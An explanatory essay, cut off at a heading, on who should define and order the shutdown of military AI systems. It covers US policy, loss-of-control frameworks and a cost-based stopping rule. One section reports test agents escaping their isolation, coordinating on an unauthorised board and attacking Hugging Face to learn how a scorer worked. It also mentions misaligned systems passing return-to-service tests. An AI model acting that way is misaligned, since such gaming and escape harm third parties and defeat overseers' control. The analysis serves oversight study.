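# Who should define and authorise the trigger for shutting down military AI systems

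## What a shutdown trigger is and who can hold it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system is software that analyses, ranks or recommends, and leaves the use of force to people. Either can behave in unintended ways, so official policy often calls for a way to switch it off. One of the ethical principles in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main US directive on autonomous weapons, calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The principle does not specify who decides which behaviour counts as unintended, or who may order a shutdown.

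A shutdown trigger is the condition under which a system must stop, together with the person or mechanism entitled to act on it. The defining authority decides what behaviour counts as grounds for stopping, and the authorising authority has the right to order the stop in a particular case. They can be different people and can work for different organisations.

### Military AI in 2026

Planners of Operation Epic Fury, the US air campaign against Iran in early 2026, relied heavily on decision-support software, working through Palantir's command platform, the Maven Smart System. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It assesses the available forces and presents a commander with options, and staff could question it in ordinary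 English through Anthropic's language model, Claude, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, explains that the user can then order a strike and follow its effects through surveillance feeds.

US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). That averages one target every 86 seconds, though many people shared the work. Over 38 days the total reached 13,000 airstrikes, and Pentagon users used 20 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*.

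It is less clear whose model was used. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude to generate and rank the first day's targets. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited xAI's Grok in a sworn statement, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*. Yet Kane and Chaudhry also report that until May 1 the Pentagon had cleared only one supplier of frontier models for its highest-classification networks. Perhaps both models ran, on different networks. Outsiders can't tell, so they don't know which supplier could have stopped which operations.

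The error rate is also unknown. The Arms Control Association notes that critics blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths in Iran. The White House maintained that every target was a legitimate military one. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early US experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that they reduced harm, although those experiments used older software in a very different war.

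On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the US military. An interim effort called Project Agincourt will bring operators, engineers and companies together to develop systems rapidly and try them out in exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The command itself "remains a concept", according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The president can create it alone, but its commander needs Senate confirmation and its budget powers may need legislation. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the Pentagon aims to establish the command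 by October 2027, but that support in Congress is uncertain.

### Five powers

Control over shutting down a military AI system involves five powers: defining the condition for shutdown, approving that definition, detecting that the condition has arisen, ordering the stop, and ordering the restart. Even a household circuit breaker divides these powers. A standards committee sets the current at which it should trip, an inspector approves the installation, a metal strip detects the overload and cuts the power, and the householder switches it back on.

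A loitering munition, such as AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, is a small flying weapon that circles over an area until it attacks. Suppose an army orders a version that can choose its own targets.

Engineers define part of the condition when they write limits on time and area into the software. The commander defines the rest by filling in the values for a mission: this valley, for the next forty minutes. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the limits that commander and operator intended must break off or ask the operator for further input. Approval sits far above both of them. Two under secretaries of defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development. They must do so again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. (A munition whose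 operator picks every target counts as semi-autonomous and skips this review.)

The software has to detect the munition straying out of its area, while the operator has to notice a family walking into the camera's view. The operator can then order the stop. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600* describes a "wave-off" function that lets an operator abort at any time and later re-engage the same target or another one, so the operator also controls the restart, at least for that flight. The newer model adds a "handoff & relay" capability for attacks beyond 100 km, according to AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600 Block 2* (2026). If handoff passes control to someone nearer the target, the person who can call off the munition may not be the person who launched it.

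Authority to restart the whole fleet can move from a soldier with a tablet to three officials in the Pentagon. If engineers rewrite a faulty targeting algorithm and the new version differs substantially from the approved one, the directive requires a fresh senior review before the restart. Project Agincourt's rapid cycles will presumably raise the question of how much rewriting counts as "substantially".

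The same powers are divided differently when the system is a language model in a command network. Suppose the model reads intelligence reports and produces a ranked list of targets. The directive covers only weapon systems, so its list of approving officials does not apply to this model. The supplier defines some conditions by training the model to refuse certain requests and by writing terms into the contract. The department defines others in its own rules, and a staff officer may add a local one, such as a rule to stop using the model if two coordinates in a row fail a check against imagery.

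In June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that made assurance (checking that AI is reliable and controllable) one of its four pillars. Kane and Chaudhry point out that it did not identify an office responsible for this work. CSIS notes that oversight of Maven has moved between Pentagon offices several times over the past decade.

A model's errors are also harder to detect than a munition outside its area, which can be identified by comparing coordinates. A model that has invented a target still produces a well-written recommendation with a precise location, and Kane and Chaudhry warn that such output encourages operators to defer to it. A supplier might spot a pattern of errors across thousands of users that no single analyst could see, but only if it can read the logs, which it may not be able to do on a classified network.

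Almost anyone can order some form of shutdown. An analyst can ignore the model, a commander can bar staff from using it, the department can take it off the network, and the supplier may be able to end access. After a shutdown, the department can bring back the same model or install a rival supplier's. It now has eight cleared suppliers to choose from, but staff will not yet have learned to recognise a replacement model's faults.

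### Kinds of stop

The mildest of these orders breaks off an engagement. AeroVironment intends the Switchblade's wave-off for cases where the operator sees non-combatants near the target (ASDNews, *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems*, 2020). The munition keeps flying, and no one has judged it faulty.

Deactivation means switching off the system or one of its functions. The directive requires clear procedures for trained operators to do this. The choice of function matters because an operator who disables automatic target selection but keeps the camera and datalink still has a useful aircraft.

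A system can also fall back to a safe state, a condition in which it can do little harm. A drone that loses its radio link might climb and circle, or fly home. Cutting power to a weapon in flight would be a poor safe state, since the armed weapon would fall on whatever is beneath it. Designers have to choose the safe state in advance, and that choice is part of the trigger's definition.

In a service withdrawal, a supplier or government remotely cuts off the software, data or connectivity that a military user depends on. A wave-off affects one munition for a few seconds, whereas withdrawal can affect every user of a model at once, including those for whom it was working well. Withdrawal need not come from the supplier. Stanley made his sworn statement in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power an xAI data centre, and eWeek reports that the government described the case as an attempt to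 shut off the power supply for AI that supports military operations. In principle, a ruling on the turbines could have stopped part of Maven even if the court knew nothing about the system.

Some weapons allow none of these. Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force officer, says in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that a land mine is difficult to control or recall once in place.

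### Why "off" is not always safe

Turning off an air-defence battery's software during an attack can be dangerous, even though shutdown is the cautious response to doubt with most machines. A battery might be guarding a base as thirty missiles and drones approach together, with software selecting and firing at them because people cannot do so fast enough. Halfway through, the operator notices that one track looks odd and might be a friendly aircraft. The battery may shoot down its own side's pilot if the software has gone wrong and the operator leaves it on, but the remaining missiles will reach the base if the operator turns off software that is working properly.

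The directive allows for this by exempting operator-supervised weapons from the senior review if they defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against such saturation attacks and target only materiel. The operator must still be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Under the directive's glossary, keeping failures down explicitly does not mean never firing. There may be a middle course for the battery, such as letting it fire only at fast ballistic tracks and returning everything else to manual control, but someone must build that option before the attack starts.

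### The stopping rule

Three quantities define the trade-off. Let *p* be the probability that the system is malfunctioning, given the information available to the person deciding. Let *C_F* be the loss from a false stop (stopping a system that was working properly) and *C_M* the loss from a missed stop (failing to stop a malfunctioning one).

Stopping is a mistake only if the system was fine, which has probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of stopping is (1 − *p*) × *C_F*. Carrying on is a mistake only if the system was faulty, so its expected cost is *p* × *C_M*. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

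*p* × *C_M* > (1 − *p*) × *C_F*

Adding *p* × *C_F* to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule:

**stop when *p* > *C_F* / (*C_F* + *C_M*)**

Only the ratio of the costs matters, so they can be measured in any unit. *C_M* should include only the damage that stopping would have prevented. If a faulty air-defence battery would have missed the incoming missiles even if left running, the damage they do should not count towards either cost.

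The staff using the language model could rank targets by hand, only more slowly, so a false stop would cause some delay, while a missed stop may send a bomb to the wrong building. If we score these harms as 1 and 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, so a fairly slight suspicion is enough to stop. For the battery in mid-attack, if we score a false stop as 20 and a missed stop as 5, the threshold is 20/25, or 80%, so the operator should keep firing until a malfunction is very likely.

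Suppose *p* is 30% in both cases. For the language model, the expected loss is 0.7 from stopping and 6 from carrying on, so the order is to stop. For the battery, the expected loss is 14 from stopping and 1.5 from carrying on, so the order is to carry on.

The harm from a false stop also changes over time. An hour after the attack, when the sky is empty, falsely stopping the battery might do a harm of 1 instead of 20, and the threshold falls to 1/6, about 17%. A trigger still fixed at 80% would be far too tolerant. Maven's threshold may be rising instead. The Pentagon's AI chief told reporters that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026), and all US combatant commands use it. The fewer alternatives a staff has left, the more harm a false stop does and the surer the staff must be before stopping the system.

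The rule is limited because nobody has good frequency data for estimating *p* for a new system in a new war, and because the formula ignores the option of waiting a few seconds for a better look. But it does show where the disagreement lies. Whoever sets the costs sets the trigger, while those who detect faults only supply *p*. If a supplier held the first pair of costs (1 and 20) and a commander the second (20 and 5) for the same system on the same day, they could agree on any *p* between 5% and 80% and still give opposite orders, so better sensors would not settle their disagreement.

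The same inequality, reversed, applies to restarting the system. But a system that is off produces no new evidence about how it behaves in use, so *p* will not fall until someone inspects, tests or repairs the system. Whoever decides when that work is good enough has real power over the restart, even if the operator switches the system back on.

### Who claims the powers

Three parties claim some share of this authority, and each has reason to weigh the costs differently.

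Governments claim the shutdown trigger on the grounds that military force lawfully belongs to them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system on which US forces depend without the federal government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as a ban on "kill switches", with contract termination as the penalty. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* reports that the memorandum also tells Hegseth to update the policy on autonomous weapons. The division of powers in the 2023 directive may therefore not last.

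Suppliers are the companies that build, train or host the systems: AeroVironment for the munition, Palantir for Maven, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI for the language models. They know most about how their products fail, and a failure to shut one down when needed can damage their reputation. Suppliers have also left military projects before. According to Newsmax, Google, Maven's original AI contractor, declined to renew its contract after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter in 2018. The arrangement that put Claude into Maven broke down over limits Anthropic wanted on its use.

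Commanders are responsible for the operation, and when somebody shuts down a working system, their own troops are usually the ones exposed to missile attack. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the important distinction is between AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets and AI that controls it. He proposes asking whether commanders and operators keep appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, favours using AI to help select targets because his analysts left much of the information they collected unread.

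## What counts as malfunction or insurrection

The stopping rule starts from *p*, the probability that a system is malfunctioning. Estimating *p* requires a definition of malfunction, which official texts leave mostly open. A supplier, an operator and a commander could agree on what a system's log recorded and still disagree about whether the system had malfunctioned, because each would judge its behaviour against a different standard.

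### The Pentagon's definitions

In its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense defines the broader term "failure" but not "malfunction". The glossary describes a failure as "an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform "as intended or designed", and lists malfunctions among the causes. Other causes include human error, coding mistakes, jamming, spoofing (sending false signals), decoys, infiltration of the supply chain and unforeseen situations.

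Under a broad definition of failure, a weapon in working order that chases an enemy decoy has failed. That definition suits engineers, who should guard against decoys as well as bugs. It would make a poor shutdown trigger, though, because an enemy with enough decoys could cause the failures needed to ground a whole fleet.

The word "perceived" causes a different problem. Read literally, the definition counts it as a failure whenever an operator believes the weapon has gone wrong, even if the operator is mistaken. The definition therefore cannot separate a false stop from a justified one. It also leaves unclear whose perception counts when the operator sees a fault and the engineer doesn't.

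An unintended engagement means using force on people or things that "commanders or operators did not intend" to attack. It includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A commander might intend to hit a bridge when the operator, who has just seen a bus on it, does not. If the weapon hits the bridge anyway, the strike could count as either intended or unintended under this wording.

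A weapon that does not fire when its operator orders it to has used no force, so it falls outside the definition of an unintended engagement, even if soldiers die for lack of covering fire. So does a strike that both the commander and the operator wanted, even if it was a war crime. The directive requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to follow the law of war, and it requires lawyers to review each weapon before the department buys or modifies it. But the deactivation clause does not list illegality as a ground for switching a weapon off. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed would add that ground with the phrase "unintended or illegal behavior".

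That clause, which the Pentagon adopted in 2020 as part of its AI principles, concerns systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior", which the glossary does not define. Several officials have duties related to the decision. The chief digital and AI officer helps turn the principles into testable requirements. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Before a weapon is fielded, senior officials check that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour that appears later. The required deactivation procedures let an operator switch a system off, but the directive does not state that the operator may do so when the commander disagrees.

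In June 2026, the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed in September at the latest. News coverage up to early December reported no published revision, so the 2023 wording is the last known public version.

The Pentagon may have finished a new text without publishing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon did this in April 2026, when it revised its doctrine on choosing targets. The doctrine is unclassified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018.

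The doctrine also affects what will count as "unintended". It describes current practice, in which a human initiates actions, and future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Any action that software started unprompted would be unintended under current practice, but starting actions would be the job of those future systems, so the person monitoring would have to judge whether the software should have started that particular action. NDTV reports that the doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on such systems but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told NDTV that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

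Public proposals for the revision focus on a different problem. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* asks for sharper lines between the categories of autonomy, since different groups use the same terms for different things. It also notes that the directive's central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no agreed definition, and that US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the setting. The same argument could be used to defend the vagueness of "unintended behavior". It is reasonable for a policy that must cover everything from jammers to missiles, but it leaves an operator with no standard to apply.

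### The international texts

NATO's members adopted six principles for AI in their 2021 strategy. The one on governability closely follows the Pentagon's and requires that users be able to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system when it shows unintended behaviour. It does not specify who decides whether behaviour is unintended. This omission matters more in an alliance than within one country's forces, because a Polish operator may be flying a drone from a German supplier under an American commander, and each government may have attached its own conditions to the mission.

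The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Dozens of states have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding. The declaration gives disengaging and deactivating a system as examples of how a state might respond to unintended behaviour. It also calls for senior officials to oversee high-consequence applications and for use within a responsible human chain of command. This implies that someone in that chain should be responsible for shutdown, but the declaration does not specify who defines the misbehaviour or orders the stop.

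A 2022 Chinese working paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons lists five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon: it is lethal, operates with full autonomy throughout its task, kills indiscriminately, can evolve beyond human expectations, and cannot be terminated once it has started. The paper describes an acceptable weapon as one that humans can suspend at any time. These definitions do not use the word "unintended", because they cover whether humans can stop a weapon and leave aside when stopping it is justified.

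The criterion is easier to check than the Western wording, but it is also easy to satisfy. Readers usually take the list to mean that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. On that reading, almost any off switch takes a weapon out of the category, including one in a locked office in the capital or, on paper, one that works by radio in a theatre where the enemy jams every frequency. China's paper requires that some human can stop the weapon but doesn't specify who.

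The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its review conference, which closed in Geneva on November 21, 2026, gave government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The conference agreed only on a process and settled nothing about deactivation or who should control it. The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a result in 2028 as well.

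The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, A News reports. A ban would help to define malfunction as well as improve safety. Behaviour can be called "unintended" only if somebody had a fairly definite expectation of what the weapon would do, and nobody can say afterwards what an unpredictable weapon was intended to do.

The convention already contains one rule that doesn't need anyone to decide when it applies. Its 1996 protocol on mines requires that at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery destroy themselves within 30 days, and that no more than one in a thousand still work after 120 days. A clock or a dying battery disables the mines. The rule works because a mine's age is a plain fact, whereas whether behaviour is unintended depends on what someone intended.

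### Four baselines

Calling a system faulty means comparing what it did with what it should have done. For a military system, at least four standards could define what it should have done.

The specification records what the designers built the system to do. Suppliers write most of it and acquisition officials accept it. It is a good standard for judging whether a fuse or a radar has malfunctioned, but a weaker one for a language model, because no document lists the correct answer to every question an intelligence officer might type.

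Users can also depart from the maker's account of how a system is used. The Turkish company STM states that a human operator fully performs the precision strikes of its Kargu-2 drone. Just Security recounts that some analysts called the drone fully autonomous after reports that forces in Libya used it without a data link against convoys and retreating fighters, and that STM disputes this description. If the analysts are right, the drone did what its users wanted, but it carried out strikes that STM had said a human operator performs.

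The operator's order is the most recent instruction. It has the advantage of being recent and the drawback that operators are sometimes wrong.

Commander's intent is a military term for the purpose of an operation and the result the commander wants. Subordinates use it when their orders no longer fit the situation, so a good lieutenant told to hold a bridge will leave it if the enemy has crossed elsewhere. Much of this intent goes unstated, such as the expectation that an air-defence battery will avoid shooting at its own air force.

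The law includes the law of war, the constitution and ordinary statutes. It outranks the other three, but it often depends on judgements that lawyers dispute for years, such as whether civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain.

The official wording is good enough when these baselines agree. For example, a munition that flies out of its area and hits a farm nobody intended to hit has breached all of them. The table covers four cases in which they disagree.

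| Case | Specification | Operator's order | Commander's intent | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drone does not fire on peaceful protesters when ordered to | Met if designers built in a rule against firing on crowds | Breached | Breached, if the commander wanted them shot | Met |
| A drone flies on after a recall order that may be spoofed | Met if the message failed the authentication check | Breached if the recall was genuine | Unknown until someone learns who sent it | Depends on the reason for the recall |
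| A swarm sent against a tank formation hunts the tanks singly after they scatter | Met | Arguably exceeded | Probably served | Unclear, since no person judged the new targets |
| An air-defence battery shoots down a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder | Met | Met, if told to fire at any unidentified track | Breached | Probably met |

**The protesters.** Under the directive's wording, the drone may have failed to work "as intended" while still working "as designed". Firing would not have been an unintended engagement, since both the operator and the commander wanted the protesters shot. The reason the drone held its fire also matters. If its designers wrote no rule about crowds, and its software mistook the protesters' banners for friendly markings, the result is lawful but an engineer would still call the drone faulty. It would also hold its fire against an enemy column with similar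 banners. A deactivation rule based only on outcomes would leave the drone in service, while one based only on the specification would have it repaired so that it could shoot at crowds again.

**The recall.** Some arithmetic shows how far the answer depends on the enemy. Suppose that nine recalls in ten are genuine, that the drone's authentication check wrongly rejects 1% of genuine ones because of garbled signals, and that it catches 95% of fakes. Of 1,000 recalls, 900 are genuine and 9 of those fail the check. Of the 100 fakes, 95 fail it. A recall that fails the check is therefore genuine with probability

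9 / (9 + 95) ≈ 9%

The stopping rule applies here, with turning back in place of shutdown. If ignoring a genuine recall does 20 times as much harm as obeying a fake one, the threshold is 1/21, about 5%, so the drone should turn back even though the message failed the check. If ignoring a genuine recall does only five times as much harm, the threshold is 1/6, about 17%, and the drone should fly on.

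An enemy who learns that the drones turn back for unauthenticated messages will send more of them. With nine fakes for every genuine recall, only 1 in 856 messages that fail authentication is genuine, and the drone should fly on under either set of costs. Engineers who set the rule before the war have to guess how often the enemy will send fakes, and a drone that follows their rule exactly will sometimes disobey a real order. When it does, the operator will see a drone that has stopped responding, just as it would with a serious fault.

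In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the formation has broken up by the time the swarm arrives. Under the directive, the swarm was semi-autonomous at launch because an operator had chosen its target group. It may have become autonomous in flight by picking out tanks itself, even though its software had not changed. Most commanders would be delighted with the result, but an official in Washington could fairly regard the swarm as a weapon operating outside its approval, and both could cite the same paragraph of the directive.

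In the friendly aircraft case, everyone followed instructions and the pilot died. The only ground for calling this a malfunction is that it went against the commander's intent, which nobody had stated. Software can compare tracks with a list of friendly codes, but it cannot check them against an unstated assumption. In practice a human has to notice the problem, will probably do so only after the first aircraft is shot down, and may not do so in time to save a second.

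Different people decide what each baseline requires: suppliers and procurement officials for the specification, operators for the order, commanders for their intent, and lawyers and courts for the law. Whoever chooses the baseline therefore also chooses who defines malfunction or insurrection. The phrase "unintended behavior" specifies neither the baseline nor the authority, so both must be chosen during an emergency.

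### Insurrection by the system and by its users

Insurrection by the system means that the system keeps acting against the instructions of those lawfully entitled to direct it. Insurrection by its users means that the people who hold the system use it to seize or keep power unlawfully. Someone watching an armed drone circle a parliament building could not tell which was happening.

A disobedient AI system and a military coup call for nearly opposite safeguards. If a system has stopped obeying, the chain of command is the obvious holder of the off switch. But if a general has taken over the defence ministry, the chain of command may be the problem. His drones may be meeting their specification, following their orders and serving their commander's intent, and breaching only the law. If they then stop obeying him, perhaps because someone built them to refuse such orders, his staff will report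 the refusal as a mutiny.

The main difficulty is establishing who is "lawfully entitled" to give an order. Software can verify that an order carries a valid cryptographic key, but not that the sender still lawfully holds the office that came with the key. During a coup, two people may both claim that office, and a court may take weeks to decide between them. Giving an outside body its own off switch helps if the army has been captured, but it also gives the plotters a second target, because anyone who seizes that switch can shut down the loyal forces' systems.

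US military law has long dealt with insurrection by people. Under Article 94 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a service member who intends to usurp or override lawful military authority commits mutiny by refusing orders or duty together with someone else, or by creating violence or a disturbance, alone or with others. Sedition, under the same article, requires creating revolt or violence together with another person, with intent to overthrow lawful civil authority.

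The offence of sedition needs little adjustment to cover people who use drones for insurrection. The drones are the means of violence, as rifles would be, and prosecutors have to prove the state of mind of the people who sent them.

The legal concept of mutiny is hard to apply to a machine. The code applies to persons, so a swarm of 50 drones that all ignore their recall is not acting "in concert" in the legal sense. Intent is a harder obstacle. A soldier who misunderstands an order, or misses it because his radio is broken, is not a mutineer. The law distinguishes him from a mutineer by his intent, and a drone may have nothing comparable.

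A workable substitute would be to observe how the system reacts to obstruction. A drone with a broken receiver misses the recall order but does nothing else to resist it. If a drone keeps finding new routes when the operator blocks its path, it is behaving as though the mission mattered more than the order. This doesn't prove that the drone intends to rebel, since a good autopilot also reroutes around a storm. But an observer can record the behaviour, and it is a reason to treat the system as harder to stop than one that is merely broken.

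Article 94 also punishes anyone, whatever their rank, who fails to do their utmost to suppress a mutiny taking place in their presence, or to report one that they know or have reason to believe is under way. A machine cannot commit mutiny, so an operator who sees one working against its instructions has no such duty under the article. General duties to obey orders and perform one's job would still apply, but they leave the decision to the commander, who may be asleep or out of contact.

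### Two accounts of losing control

AI safety researchers have tried to classify the same cases without borrowing from criminal law. The *Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, treats malfunction as the trigger for any loss of control and divides it into misalignment and pure malfunction. In misalignment, the system's goals, and therefore its actions, depart from what humans intended. In pure malfunction, the system stops working as intended although its goals are not at fault. The paper's example is a string of characters that rarely appeared in the training data of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. When asked what the string meant, the model explained the word "distribute" instead.

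The distinction between malfunction and misalignment helps decide what to do after a shutdown. A patch may fix a pure malfunction. Misalignment has no dependable remedy yet, and a system with the wrong goals may behave well in the test that decides whether it returns to service. Stix and colleagues add that a malfunction does serious damage only if the system also has the means and permissions to do harm, and they count military targeting among the high-stakes settings.

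As a definition, though, it has the same problem as the baselines. The humans whose intentions matter include developers "and/or" deployers, and in the armed forces these are often a company and a government in open disagreement. The drone over the protesters is misaligned with its commander's intentions even though it does exactly what its designers intended.

Stix and colleagues quote a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that defines loss of control to include a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming by human designers or operators". Suppose designers have programmed a drone not to fire on crowds and an operator orders it to. The drone acts contrary to its programming if it fires and contrary to its instruction if it doesn't. Both count as loss of control under the bill, so the definition cannot help anyone decide whether to switch the drone off.

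*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival account that starts from the people rather than the machine. It defines being in control as being able to "set and get goals", meaning to choose something attainable that would not happen anyway and then reliably bring it about. This requires the ability to set and change goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinate parts whose goals fit the overall one.

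On this account, an off switch is only one possible means of control. The crew of the air-defence battery can shut it down at any moment, but if doing so lets the missiles through, they still command the machine but have lost control of the base's safety, which is what they cared about. Conversely, a commander who cannot recall a drone may still be in control of the battle if nothing important depends on that drone.

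Chin and colleagues argue that control is also relative to who is in control and at what level. In the protester case, the operator has lost control of the drone and the commander has lost control of the square, but the citizens in the square still control a good deal, so the question of whether "humans" lost control has no sensible answer.

This account would make a poor shutdown trigger. Chin and colleagues deliberately leave "plausible" and "reliable" for each goal-setter to define. Control can fail through enemy jamming, bad planning or overload as easily as through anything an AI does, so a loss of control does not show that the system should be stopped. The account is also neutral about lawfulness, so it would count a competent dictator as in control. It is useful mainly because it raises the question of whose control a given trigger protects.

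### The attack on Hugging Face

A civilian case from July 2026 offers a test of these ideas. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with software tools. From July 11 to 13, a swarm of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

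METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. The evaluation involved about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that the agents' activity seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less at stealing the answers.

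A fault explains only part of what happened. The isolation barrier failed because of an ordinary defect, but that doesn't explain why 700 agents went through it. They were competent and organised, and they pursued something closely related to the task they had been set. Under the division by Stix and colleagues, the barrier suffered a pure malfunction and the agents were misaligned. This case is easier than most military ones because OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so there was only one set of intentions to consider.

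Disobedience is harder to establish. OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack had ended, so nobody who understood what the agents were doing could have ordered them to stop. They did override a standing restriction, their isolation, but it is debatable whether a barrier counts as an instruction to a system that can find a way around it. Soldiers who leave camp through a gap in the fence have still broken the rules, but they know what the fence is for, and the agents may not have understood the purpose of their isolation.

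This was not mutiny under Article 94, even setting aside that the agents were not persons. They acted in concert, on a scale few human mutinies have reached, but by METR's account they were trying to do well on a test, with no wish to override anyone's authority. Yet if insurrection by the system means only sustained action against the instructions of those entitled to direct it, three days of coordinated attack from behind a broken barrier nearly qualifies. A definition that requires intent would therefore exclude the most organised misbehaviour by AI agents on public record, but dropping that requirement would mean treating programs that were, in effect, cheating in an exam as rebels.

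The looser definition is probably safer for a shutdown trigger. The unsanctioned messages were an observable breach, and an automatic stop on any contact between isolated agents would have worked without anyone having to infer the agents' goals. It would cause some false stops, but these do little harm in a test environment. The same rule would be useless in a drone swarm whose members have to communicate, and someone would have to specify which messages are suspicious.

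Chin and colleagues' approach also draws attention to the party a system harms. OpenAI lost control of its evaluation, chiefly through a failure of sensing, but kept control at a higher level. It could contain the agents, and it later paused part of its model training for two weeks, as Axios reported in August. Hugging Face had set none of the agents' goals and could not switch them off, yet it disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it. Military systems are likely to repeat that pattern. The people under a malfunctioning weapon may well notice the malfunction first, but none of the official texts gives them a way to report it to someone who can stop the weapon.

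## The view that governments should decide

Official texts don't settle who should judge a faulty military AI system. Many people would say that its government should define the grounds for stopping it and order the stop, and that companies should be able to do neither without the government's consent. The Trump administration made this US policy in June 2026. But a government includes a president, a defence department, a legislature and courts, and within days members of Congress had claimed part of this power.

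### The case for public authority

Supporters start from a principle that the German sociologist Max Weber set out in 1919, when he defined the state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. A soldier who kills an enemy in battle under lawful orders commits no crime because he acts with public authority, while a security guard who killed for his employer's reasons probably would. Voters can remove the politicians who hold that authority, but not the board of a software company. On this view, a company that stops a strike, even a badly planned one, has made a military decision that nobody elected it to make. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum, bases public trust in the armed forces on an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from the democratic process down to the troops.

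Governments also answer for what their weapons do, whoever built them. In the Montreux Document of 2008, 17 states including the United States affirmed that a state keeps its obligations under international law when it hires private military companies. If a US munition hits a hospital because its software misread an image, the country where the hospital stands will complain to the US government. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) notes that the state remains legally accountable for military action even when it relies on companies for models, computing power and data.

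Supporters conclude that whoever is held responsible for a military AI system should control its shutdown. This argument is stronger for authorising a shutdown than for defining what should trigger it. An airline is liable if it keeps flying a faulty aircraft, but it may need the manufacturer to tell it whether the aircraft is faulty.

The rest of the case concerns reliability. Suppose a headquarters has cut its targeting staff from 40 analysts to 8 because a language model now sorts the reports. If the supplier ends access during an enemy attack, the commander can't get the other 32 analysts back within hours. An enemy could also try to trigger a shutdown by hacking the company or threatening its staff. Wei and Shu argue that once an institution has built its work around a company's models, the possibility of withdrawal gives the company bargaining power, even if it never withdraws them.

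This is a strong argument against letting outsiders control a shutdown switch on their own. It doesn't show that the government will use its own switch well, and a weapon that nobody can stop isn't reliable either.

### What the presidential memorandum requires

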